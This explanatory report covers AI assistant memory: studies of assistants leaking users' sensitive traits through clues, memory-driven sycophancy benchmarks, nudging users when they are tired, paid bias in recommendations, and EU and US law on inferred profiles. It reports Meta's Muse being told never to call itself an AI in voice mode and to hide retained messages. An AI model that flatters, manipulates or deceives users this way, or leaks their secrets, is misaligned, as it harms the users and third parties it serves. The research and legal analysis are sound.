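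A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. It had no access to the memory or to a list of possible answers. Because it might guess correctly by luck, the researchers repeated the test without the three sensitive records and subtracted the result:

leakage = correct guesses with the sensitive records − correct guesses without them

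As in CIMemories, each model wrote five replies, and one revealing reply was enough to count.

| Model | Named the attribute | Recipient could guess it | Named it, with a privacy instruction | Recipient could guess it, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
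| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The instruction told the models not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed. It almost eliminated explicit statements of the attribute in four of the five models, and they still met over 90% of the tasks' real requirements. But the recipient could often guess the attribute anyway. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason didn't do much to prevent this either. Without the instruction, it named the attribute in 18% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 5% at the highest, but the rate of correct first guesses only fell from 42% to 35%.

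Several clues that are harmless separately can reveal a lot together. The clues that gave away pregnancy included requests for non-alcoholic drinks, fully cooked food and an aisle seat. Suppose that 2% of a hotel's guests are pregnant, and that pregnant guests are three times as likely as others to ask for non-alcoholic drinks, ten times as likely to ask for fully cooked food and twice as likely to ask for an aisle seat. If the requests are otherwise unrelated, the odds multiply:

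(2 / 98) × 3 × 10 × 2 ≈ 1.22

Odds of 1.22 to 1 equal a probability of 55%, whereas the drinks request alone would have raised the probability only to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a filter that looks for the word "pregnant" would miss this inference.

Removing the name of a sensitive attribute from the assistant's memory doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues took out every such name but kept the surrounding details, so that a tax record no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. With the privacy instruction, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before the names were removed. A bare statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes" led to fewer correct guesses, at 14.0%. Details seem to suggest more special arrangements to a model, and those arrangements reveal the attribute.

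The gap between naming and guessing depends partly on how the test defines naming. A reply that mentioned keeping kosher or studying the Torah counted as a clue, not as naming Judaism, although few readers would notice the difference. The guessing model also had instructions to look for private attributes. A busy travel coordinator probably wouldn't look for them, but a company that runs every incoming message through its own software might. Some users may also be happy to reveal a condition in return for a suitable room, but this still counts as a leak in the test because nobody asked them.

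In the hotel example, the assistant can ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine. The user gets what she needs, and because plenty of guests want a refrigerator, the request is unlikely to reveal her reason. This approach fits both the control test and contextual integrity. Under either, the assistant should check with her before sending a request that would reveal more.

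### Facts that only add up later

A message can also reveal something that the user never said in any one conversation. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment and mentions the booking code in another conversation. A public directory entry that comes up later shows that the code refers to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each note is harmless on its own, but together they show that the user is going to counselling there on that date.

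The researchers built 288 cases like this and tested six memory systems on them. Each system stored the conversations in order and supplied notes for an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, such as writing a packing list. In 5.9–13.9% of cases, depending on the system, at least two of three answers stated the whole secret (what the service was, where and when). With the full transcripts instead of notes, the figure was 22.9%.

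The model that wrote these answers, Qwen3.5-9B, was small and completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks with any memory system, so the rates are weak evidence about leading assistants. But the timing problem doesn't depend on the model. The software may save the date before the entry that makes it sensitive comes up. That entry is public information and isn't about the user, so it falls outside what a filter for sensitive personal facts is meant to stop. Yang and colleagues also found that removing the details that linked the notes could change whether the model stated the secret, even when the service, place and date remained visible. To catch such cases, a filter would have to combine the notes and draw the sensitive inference itself.

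## When knowledge of preferences is used to steer people

In those cases, the user was harmed because someone else learned her secret. A profile can also harm the user while staying confidential. An assistant uses its notes about her to decide what to suggest, what to leave out and how to word it, and she is worse off if this leads her into decisions she wouldn't otherwise make.

### The comfortable cage

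In 2005, FIDIS asked whether surroundings that adapt to people might leave them living in a "sophisticated and comfortable cage". Wim Schreurs and Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who wrote that part of FIDIS's report, posed this as a question and did not claim to know the answer. Their worry rests on four premises:

1. A system that records people's behaviour can find patterns they are not aware of.
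2. It acts on those patterns without their seeing it.
3. Its actions affect how they behave afterwards.
4. Their new behaviour goes into the profile as evidence that the profile was right.

If all four hold, people end up following a description of themselves that they have never read.

Systems can find patterns that people miss, as the ChatGPT users learned when inferences from their own chats startled them. Schreurs and Hildebrandt observed that people become transparent to the company while the profiling stays invisible to them. They doubted that a right to see one's data would help much, because there is so much of it. An assistant's adjustments are even harder to notice, because a user sees only one answer and not the one a stranger would have received. There is less evidence that such systems change behaviour, but the resident of the Texas apartment did start to live more as the apartment's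 model predicted.

As with the shower that recorded its own setting as the user's choice, a profile can then confirm itself. Suppose a woman likes Italian and Thai food equally, but two of the first three dinners her assistant books happen to be Italian. It concludes that she prefers Italian and suggests that from then on. Seven times out of ten she accepts without thinking, and otherwise she follows her own taste. If a is the share of suggestions she accepts without thinking, and q is the share of Italian dinners she would choose for herself, the share she actually eats is

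a + (1 − a) × q

which is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. The assistant's prediction is now right 85% of the time, and a company that checked its accuracy would be pleased. Even if she really preferred Thai and would choose Italian only 30% of the time, 79% of her dinners would be Italian. The profile would correct itself only if she accepted fewer than about 29% of suggestions without thinking, because most of her dinners would then be Thai. None of these dinners is a bad one, which is what makes the cage comfortable.

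Schreurs and Hildebrandt were also concerned about people who differ from the group. If the early suggestions come from a group profile, the same loop pulls unusual people towards what is normal for everyone else.

In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, Brey (2006) defines autonomy as the ability to form one's own goals and values, make one's own decisions and act on them. A smart object can interfere with its owner's actions by doing something she doesn't want, and with her decisions by telling her what she needs. Brey argues that better technology won't solve this, because the owner loses control whether the object predicts her wishes badly or well. An object that predicts them badly will often act against them, while a more accurate one will probably use calculations too complex to explain, so an owner who disagrees with it has to distrust either the object or herself.

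Relying on someone else's good judgment may not take away a person's control. Patients follow doctors' advice without being able to check the reasoning, and few people would call them unfree. But a patient can ask another doctor, while someone who uses only one AI assistant has no other assistant that knows them as well.

### The case for handing over routine choices

Supporters of ambient intelligence thought it would give people more control. Brey recounts that David Tennenhouse, a vice president of Intel Research, argued that people surrounded by hundreds of computers can't give instructions to each one. Trying to do so would leave them doing little besides entering input for their own appliances. Leaving minor decisions to machines that anticipate their needs would free their attention for decisions that matter. For example, a parent who doesn't have to keep track of dishwasher tablets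 would have more time to think about schools.

FIDIS's *RFID, Profiling, and AmI* compares an environment that adjusts itself to the autonomic nervous system. People don't complain that their heart rate changes without their consent, so it would be odd to complain that a door opens or a room warms up by itself. FIDIS also describes such a system as a digital butler that stays one step ahead of its employer. People who dislike what the system does can overrule it, and even critics who expected smart objects to be patronising thought a manual override was the minimum requirement.

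This argument is strong for doors and heating. FIDIS was more worried about profiles that affect things like insurance prices, and thought the important question was whether people could detect misuse and counter it. People can override only what they notice, so the woman can't overrule a decision not to mention a Thai restaurant. FIDIS also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned that filtering caters to people's existing tastes and doesn't help them form new ones. On his view, even a perfectly loyal butler has a drawback, because democracy depends on people coming across things they wouldn't have chosen.

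Neither side objects to delegation itself. FIDIS wrote in another report that people can be autonomous without being isolated, but that they need to be able to see the profiles companies may apply to them and to adapt their own. Tennenhouse likewise assumes that the machines respond to their owners' needs. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people who hand over a choice so they can stop thinking about it will still check how the machine makes it.

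### An assistant that can argue

An assistant can influence its user by giving reasons, choosing which options to mention and answering objections, whereas a heating system can only change the temperature. In 2006, Brey imagined a similar system, a bathroom mirror that tells a man called George that he and his wife, Susan, look tired and that it has looked into a solution. It has considered his preferences and budget, and checked with his employer's computer that he can take time off. It recommends eight days in Hawaii, priced at $900 if he agrees within ten minutes, and urges him to make himself and Susan happy.

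Everything the mirror says may be true, and George may well need a holiday. But it brings up his tiredness when it has something to sell, doesn't mention cheaper remedies such as going to bed earlier, and sets a deadline that leaves little time to ask Susan. Conversation gives George some protection because he can ask why it chose Hawaii or whether a week at home would be enough, though whether that helps depends on how honestly the mirror answers.

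In experiments so far, information about the listener has added less to persuasion than one might expect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, but other large studies found that tailored messages had little advantage over good generic ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments that personalised messages in three ways: by putting people's initial attitudes and reasons into the prompt, by training models on personalised conversations, and by training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply for each person. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), this kind of personalisation had a small effect compared with model size, later training and rhetorical strategy.

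A wrong profile can also make an assistant less persuasive. In the two studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other.

These results suggest that assistants persuade mainly by arguing well, which they can do without knowing the person. But the experiments mostly used a few demographic facts or stated opinions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation, and most of the research it reviewed used one-off situations such as rating a single message. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an assistant with a year of notes on someone, which can try an argument in March, record that it failed and try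 another in April.

### Memories that make an assistant agree

An assistant can also steer people without anyone intending it, through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored memories make assistants more sycophantic.

The test set has 500 cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 notes about an imaginary user. In 200 cases, the notes included a belief or trait that shouldn't affect the answer. In one example of a bad reply, the model says a lodge should display mounted animals because the user believes taxidermy is honourable. Another 200 cases tested whether notes on one subject would appear in answers about an unrelated one, such as school memories in an answer about health. In the remaining 100, a good answer needed the notes, so a model couldn't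 do well overall by ignoring them.

Each of 18 models answered every question of the first two kinds three times, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as a failure, and a model failed a case if any of its three answers failed. The median model failed 98% of the sycophancy cases and 53% of those about unrelated subjects.

| Model | Sycophantic on the first attempt | Sycophantic at least once in three | Used an unrelated memory at least once in three | Failed to use all the useful memories |
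|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 82% | 18% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76% | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 100% | 60% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 99% | 100% | 86% | 5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to select combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't mean that assistants flatter people in nearly every conversation. Counting the worst of three attempts also raises the figures, although the median for sycophancy on the first attempt is still about 87%. All 18 models are older than today's leading ones.

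The comparisons within the experiment are more informative. When the researchers removed the notes, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average, so memory caused much of the problem but not all of it. Some of that 30% may be scoring error, because the scoring model could still read the notes and may have marked answers as agreeing with beliefs that the answering model never received. When the researchers swapped in notes from other cases, sycophancy fell to between 6% and 42%, so the content of the notes mattered, not just their presence.

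When the models received only the notes whose embeddings closely matched the question, sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the cases in which memory was useful, up from 20%. Having another model choose the notes raised this failure rate much less, but left sycophancy nearly unchanged. A user's opinion about a subject is usually relevant to a question about it, so a filter that selects relevant notes will tend to include the opinion.

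Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared memory with an ordinary transcript. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on which that belief would lead it astray. Their measure is the share of questions the model got right with no earlier conversation but answered with the user's mistake once it had one:

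sycophancy = P(answer is the user's mistake | answer was right without the conversation)

They tested several models with three commercial memory systems, called Mem0, MemOS and Zep. These are the results for GPT-5.2, where the first row shows how much its answers varied by chance:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
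| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes did more harm than the full conversation, apparently because memory systems tend to save what the user said and drop the assistant's replies, including any corrections. When the researchers had the assistant criticise the user's mistake instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. If the user also admitted the mistake, it fell to 6.9%. The notes also moved models towards the user's beliefs when those beliefs were correct. With correct beliefs in memory, models corrected 72–87% of their original wrong answers to moral questions.

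The large effect appears only on moral questions, where an assistant has some reason to respect its user's values. The result is still worrying because Bensal and colleagues chose stories in which people broadly agree about which action was wrong. But it would be a mistake to expect the same rate for medical facts, and the conversations were artificial.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) tested models using two weeks of real interaction context from 38 people. Memory profiles produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so a long context may itself increase agreement. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately.

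Two other studies suggest the same. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that one memory system raised a small model's average accuracy but also raised its sycophancy on one task from 25% to 35%. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that user profiles can bias factual answers towards what would suit the user.

These experiments measured models' answers and did not test whether users' beliefs changed, but they show how the loop behind the comfortable cage could work with opinions as well as choices about dinner. For example, a man might tell an assistant that his colleagues are jealous of him. The assistant saves this, and its next piece of advice takes the jealousy for granted. He repeats the advice as his own view, and the assistant saves that too. Unlike the mirror, the assistant isn't being used to sell him anything.

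### Notes on what works

Meta's agent Muse records both what its user wants and how to influence them. TIME found this hypothetical example in Muse's internal instructions: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

The instructions also tell Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases. In voice mode, it must never call itself an AI. Meta told TIME that users control how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things. But the original message may stay visible in the chat after Muse forgets what it learned, and the instructions tell Muse not to mention this. A friendly manner may not change what people do, however. *Sensed but Not Told* reports that experiments with emotional language and personality in charity conversations changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

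The note that the user "responds better" at 10 PM could be entirely helpful if, for example, she has small children and can't look at her phone until they are asleep. But she may instead be tired by then and say yes to things she would refuse at lunch. The note doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it records only that she acted on the message.

Suppose a user has told her agent that she wants to spend less on clothes, and the agent has found that she does most of her shopping after ten. It could remind her at ten of the budget she set. The agent would then be adapting to her preference, because it would be using her shopping pattern to help her do what she said she wanted.

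It could instead show her jackets at ten because she is more likely to buy one. Suppose she buys five jackets and regrets one for every 100 offers at noon, but buys fifteen and regrets eleven for every 100 offers after ten. She is happy with four jackets either way, so the later offers add only purchases she regrets. They exploit a weakness, but a system that counts purchases would infer that she likes evening offers. It could detect the difference only by asking her later or counting returns.

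Or it could work more slowly, changing her preference by praising expensive brands and mentioning what her friends wear, until after a year she no longer wants to spend less. Asking her afterwards wouldn't reveal this, because she would say she was glad she bought every jacket.

One possible test is whether she would accept the method if she knew about it beforehand. She would probably accept the reminder and reject offers timed for when she is tired. The slow campaign is harder to judge, since people also change their minds for good reasons. If the agent had told her that cheap jackets wear out in a year and let her check, she might have come to prefer expensive ones without anybody wronging her. Sunstein's objection to filtering also implies that an assistant should sometimes introduce people to things they don't yet like. A rule against ever changing a preference would therefore be too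 strict, and would create the cage that FIDIS described. It matters more whether she could recognise the attempt and weigh the reasons for herself, and whether the agent gained anything from her answer.

### Advertising as a motive

Brey expected smart objects to become commercial agents that mix their users' interests with those of businesses. They would focus on needs that somebody could profit from. Companies could use the authority of an object its owner already trusted instead of relying on their own arguments. He cites the consultancy Accenture's idea for a Barbie doll that would check its wardrobe and order new outfits with the child's pocket money, perhaps without the child knowing.

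A small bias towards paid recommendations would be hard to detect. Suppose an assistant scores hotels by

score = value to the user + λ × payment from the hotel

where λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to the payment. One hotel is worth 8 to the user and pays nothing, while another is worth 7 and pays 2. If λ is 0, the assistant recommends the better hotel, but if λ is above 0.5, it recommends the other one. The user still gets a good hotel, and if the notes record that she likes quiet places, the assistant can truthfully tell her that it is quiet. She could discover the bias only by finding the hotel it left out.

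Meta's assurance that Muse's data stays out of its advertising system is a meaningful limit, because it keeps what people tell their agent out of the advertisements they see elsewhere. But the assurance only covers where the data goes, and a company can also use a profile commercially without moving it, as Google's Protected Audience did in the browser. TIME does not report that Muse takes payment for recommendations, but an agent that buys groceries chooses between brands every week, and without sharing any data about its user, it could favour a brand that paid.

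## How the law treats inferred preferences

A user who suspects her assistant of favouring a paying brand can't object until she knows how it used her profile. Lawyers at FIDIS raised the same problem in 2005, arguing that without a right to know when a service relies on profiling, people can't check how far a company is adapting to their preferences and how far it is changing those preferences to suit its own. They looked for such a right in EU law and found that it often did not apply.

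### Profiles of people nobody has identified

The law at the time was the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which covered information about an identified or identifiable person. That scope suits a file on one customer but suits group profiles badly, because a company can build them from anonymous data and apply them to strangers.

In one of FIDIS's examples, a concert organiser sells tickets online and collects each buyer's name, address and age. It then makes the data anonymous, works out that 64% of the audience is under 18, and adds 5% to the price of a drink that 17-year-olds like. The directive covered the ticket sale but not the calculation or the price rise, because the data no longer related to anyone identifiable. A buyer could in principle refuse to let the organiser use her age this way, but she might not get a ticket.

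In another example, a restaurant reads musical tastes from its guests' anonymous devices and plays what most of them like. FIDIS concluded that the directive did not apply at any stage, although the restaurant was responding to everyone's preferences. The restaurant could use the same equipment to adjust its prices, which guests would probably mind more than the music.

FIDIS also described "masking", in which a company uses an insignificant fact that correlates with a sensitive one. For example, food purchases can indicate a person's religion or health, so a company that uses only purchase data could avoid the strict rules on sensitive data.

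Most assistants avoid the first of these gaps because their users have accounts and are easy to identify. The gap returns for users who follow the older advice to hide their identity, because hiding it weakens their claim to see how the service classified them. For example, a woman who sends a question with an anonymous credential and gets an answer shaped by a group profile may have no legal right to find out which profile it was.

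### Ambient law

In surroundings that collect data all the time, telling people about every use of their data would mean constant notices, which FIDIS thought people wouldn't have time to read or might not understand. It therefore proposed "ambient law", under which companies would state their purposes for using data in a form that software can read. A guest's device could then accept "adjust the heating", refuse "sell to advertisers" and ask her about anything her instructions didn't cover. It could also reject contracts that broke consumer law.

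In *The Challenges of Ambient Law and Legal Protection in the Profiling Era* (2010), Mireille Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops argued that data protection law concentrates on personal data, while the power lies in the knowledge that companies extract from it. They also argued that written rules have little effect on machines that make decisions faster than anyone can read, so lawmakers should build legal protection into the machines. This protection requires both tools that hide people's data and tools that show them which profiles a company may be applying to them. The company could disclose the profiles, or a person's own software could infer them from how the company treats her.

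Hildebrandt and Koops were concerned that building rules into technology could stop people from challenging them. Someone can break a written rule and then argue in court that it was wrong or didn't fit the case, but not if a device makes the forbidden act impossible. They therefore wanted a legislature to adopt the rules and courts to be able to review them, which distinguishes ambient law from a manufacturer's own settings.

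A 2025 California law requires web browsers, from January 2027, to offer a signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. The European Commission proposed machine-readable choices in its digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Latvia objected, in comments collected by the Council of the European Union, that these choices and two neighbouring provisions fit poorly with the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. Such signals let users refuse the sale of their data, but they don't let users see their profiles.

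### What the GDPR covers

The GDPR, which replaced the Data Protection Directive in 2018, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests, behaviour and "personal preferences". An assistant that works out what someone likes from her chats is therefore profiling her. This is legal if the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, has one of six grounds for it. The most relevant are consent, a contract that requires the processing, and a legitimate interest that the user's interests don't override.

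The courts took longer to settle whether a conclusion about someone is her personal data. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether applicants for Dutch residence permits could see the legal analysis in their files. It held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not. In 2017 it ruled in favour of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and asked for his script. It held that the examiner's comments were his personal data, because an opinion counts if it relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A note about a user's character looks much more like an examiner's comment than a legal analysis.

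The Court has also gone a long way towards closing the masking loophole.

| Ruling | The data | Why the strict rules applied |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian officials, 2022 | The name of an official's partner, published online | Readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation |
| Meta, 2023 | Visits to websites and apps on sensitive subjects | The visits could reveal sensitive facts, whether or not the conclusion was right or Meta wanted it |
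| Lindenapotheke, 2024 | Online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell | The orders said something about health, even though the customer might be buying for someone else |

On this reasoning, a note that somebody never takes calls between Friday evening and Saturday evening may be special-category data, although it does not mention religion. But the reasoning is hard to limit. It would also cover nearly any long conversation with an assistant, and the category would then no longer distinguish sensitive data from other personal data.

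The classification matters because a contract with the user is not enough for special-category data, and the provider usually needs her explicit consent. Claude's opt-in for sensitive notes comes closer to explicit consent than a memory that saves them by default, though the original message about an illness is also health data.

### Reuse, copies and decisions

A controller has to specify its purpose when it collects data, and can reuse the data only for compatible purposes. Compatibility depends on factors such as the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive it is and how the reuse would affect them. This test is the part of the GDPR closest to contextual integrity. A provider that noted a pregnancy to adapt recipes would have trouble justifying the sale of that information to a pram shop. FIDIS complained that companies defined their purposes so broadly that almost any use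 fitted, and this is still a weakness. The Court set an outer limit in 2024, when it ruled that Meta could not use all the data it held on a person for advertising without restrictions on time or type of data.

People can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, and have data erased if, for example, the controller no longer needs it. They also have a right to move data to a competitor in a usable format, but only data they "provided". EU regulators interpret this to include records of what people did, but not what the company concluded. Someone who switches assistants can therefore take her requests for recipes without meat, but the right doesn't cover the old assistant's inference that she is vegetarian. She can still find that inference in her copy of the data and enter it into the new assistant herself.

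A separate article restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave read the directive's version as a right that people had to exercise, while Belgium wrote it into national law as a ban. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that the article is a ban with exceptions, and that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In a 2025 case about a phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a contract for ten euros a month, the Court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data.

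These rights are strong, but they offer little protection against the comfortable cage. No single dinner suggestion significantly affects anyone, and the article has no provision for the combined effect of a thousand. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems but leaves a similar gap. It bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation if the result is significant harm, but its list doesn't include being tired at 10 PM.

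The GDPR's closest provision to ambient law is its requirement of data protection by design and by default. Controllers must build safeguards into their systems and, by default, process only the data necessary for each purpose. They may take cost and the state of technology into account, so they can argue that a server whose data they cannot read would be too expensive.

### A right to reasonable inferences

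Most of these rules concern the data that goes into a system. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that the law protects people much less against the inferences a system draws, which they called "economy class" personal data. Nowak, for example, could see the examiner's comments, but the Court made clear that the right to correct data would not let him change his answers, and data protection law gave him little power to dispute the grade.

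Their proposal applies to high-risk inferences. These are inferences that damage privacy or reputation, or that nobody can easily verify but that feed into important decisions. Before using one, the controller would have to explain three things:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose or decision
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

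People could challenge the inference afterwards if they found the explanation inadequate. The first condition applies even when an inference is accurate. A lender might correctly find that people who type in capital letters default more often, but it would still have to justify judging people by how they type.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would be hard to apply because regulators would have to decide which conclusions are acceptable to draw from which facts, with little law to guide them. Companies would also object that explaining their methods gives away trade secrets. The proposal was written with banks and advertisers in mind, where one model makes the same kind of inference about everyone. An AI assistant makes new kinds of inference in every conversation, so its developer could at best justify categories of inference in advance, for example by ruling out inferences about health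 from spelling. Some of the proposal may also no longer be necessary, because the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, and later rulings on sensitive data and credit scores are stricter than the case law Wachter and Mittelstadt started from.

The demand for reliability still applies to assistants despite these objections. A provider whose confidence scores were as weak as those in General User Models would struggle to justify storing a conclusion about someone's mind as fact.

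### "User is afraid of failing at work"

If a woman asks an assistant three times in a week to check a presentation, the assistant might save the note "user is afraid of failing at work". The note is her personal data because it is an assessment linked to her account. It could also be special-category data, depending on the notes around it. Notes about sleeping pills and a Thursday appointment could, together with this one, reveal an illness, even though fear of failure is not itself an illness.

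The provider also needs a legal ground for the processing. It could rely on its contract with her, but in the 2023 Meta case the Court held that processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and doubted that personalised content was. An assistant can check slides without inferring why she keeps asking, so the provider would need to rely on consent or a legitimate interest instead. If it relies on a legitimate interest, she has a right to object.

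A user can get a copy of a note that an assistant has inferred about her and have it erased. Having it corrected is harder, because her word is the only evidence that it is wrong, and the provider can reply that it recorded an impression. A note such as "User asked for three checks of one presentation" would be indisputably accurate and nearly as useful. If the provider does record the inference, "User may be anxious about this presentation" would at least identify it as a guess.

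Most of the remaining legal questions depend on what the note is used for. Using it to phrase criticism gently is close to her reason for using the assistant, but using it to sell her a coaching course is not. If her employer supplies the assistant and its software uses such notes to rank staff for promotion, the rules on automated decisions also apply.

### A page about someone who never signed up

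The case of the man whose friend goes to a meeting every Tuesday is harder. He could write everything he suspects in a paper diary, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for such activities. A provider whose own instructions determine what its agent records about a user's contacts, as Meta's do for Muse, would struggle to argue that it only stores the user's private notes.

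A page saying that the friend is recovering from alcoholism contains health data about him. The provider would normally need his explicit consent, which he can't have given to a company he has no dealings with. It would also have to tell him that it holds the data, usually within a month, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If he asks for a copy of his data, the provider has to find a page that may call him only "T." and also protect the privacy of the man who wrote about him.

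Read strictly, the GDPR leaves little room for such a page. But it also makes no exception for short-lived inferences, so an assistant that works out that the friend is in recovery is processing his health data, even if it does so only to answer one question.

If the profile and the software stay entirely on the man's phone and send nothing to a company, the personal exemption probably covers all of the processing. His friend would then have no data protection rights, even though this design protects the man best.

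### The digital omnibus

The Commission presented the omnibus on 19 November 2025, and several of its changes would affect assistants' memory. One concerned the definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data would no longer necessarily count as personal just because it could be used to identify someone. A company that stores assistants' notes under user numbers instead of names could have argued that the notes were not personal data in its hands.

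EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised two further changes, which would have weakened the ban on automated decisions and treated reuse of data for research as compatible with any original purpose. Because the proposal also widened the definition of research, EDRi expected companies to use the second change for commercial AI development. The Commission also wanted to let sensitive data remain in AI systems where removing it would take disproportionate effort. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarises a February 2026 opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities asked for clearer limits on this exception for "incidental or residual" data. A note that an assistant saves on purpose seems to be neither incidental nor residual, but a provider might say that the health details in it were a by-product.

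Member states removed some of these changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text without those affecting automated decisions or the definition of personal data. According to White, the position governments agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and allows the use of sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb called the result a massive loophole for AI companies. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), by contrast, had attacked an earlier Council draft for leaving too much to the regulators whose strict readings, in its view, had made reform necessary.

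None of it is law yet. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments there. LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) records that on 19 November 2026 a coalition of civil-society groups, unions and companies was still appealing to legislators to protect people's rights. The GDPR's existing rules on profiling therefore still apply as of early December 2026.

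Regulators have done little to show how those rules apply to memory, and their best-known chatbot cases concern other issues. Italy's authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over its training data, its lack of information for users and its missing age checks. In 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI could not correct it. OpenAI had difficulty because the error came from the model itself, a defence that a provider could not use for a stored note.

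### American states

California's privacy law is more explicit about inferences than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can see such inferences even if the business drew them itself from public records, but that the business need not reveal its methods. Connecticut's right of access has also covered inferences since July 2026.

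The right to delete is narrower in California. It covers only information that a business collected from the person, so a provider could argue that it doesn't cover the provider's own conclusions. The friend in recovery would have an even weaker claim, because everything on his page came from somebody else. Californians can also limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but not if the business collects it without the purpose of inferring anything about them.

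Colorado has the rule that best fits an assistant. Its privacy regulations, in force since 2023, define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, and normally require consent for them. A business does not need consent for people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the business shares the inference with nobody, uses it for nothing else, and deletes it within 24 hours of finishing the task. An assistant could leave the wine out of tonight's recipe on those terms, but it would need the woman's consent to keep the underlying inference past that deadline.

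## Choosing what an assistant should infer, store and forget

Colorado's rule separates using an inference from keeping it. An assistant's designers also have to decide whether to guess or ask, how much to write down, which tasks may use a note, how long to keep it, where to store it, who can read it and how the user can change it. A switch that turns memory on settles most of these choices at once, although each has its own drawbacks.

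Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a low-salt soup recipe in January, and for a dozen more low-salt recipes over the next three months. In March she mentions that her father had a stroke last year. In April she starts booking restaurants through the assistant. She never tells it that she cooks the low-salt dishes for her father, who comes to lunch every Sunday, and that she eats whatever she likes the rest of the week.

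### Asking or guessing

The recipes fit several explanations. She may be on a diet, cook for someone else, worry that strokes run in her family or just dislike salt. The reason hardly matters when the assistant suggests a soup, but if it assumes she is on a diet, it may pick the wrong restaurant for a Friday dinner with friends.

Let p be the probability that a guess is right, L the harm if it is wrong and c the nuisance of a question. If her answer would settle the matter, asking is better when

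c < (1 − p) × L

Suppose p is 60% and asking her a question counts as a loss of 1. A wrong guess about one soup is also a loss of 1, because she can add salt. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.4, so the assistant shouldn't ask. But if it saves the guess and applies it to twenty meals, the expected loss is 8, unless she notices and corrects it. These numbers are invented, but they show why the assistant may need to ask before storing a guess that it could reasonably use once without asking.

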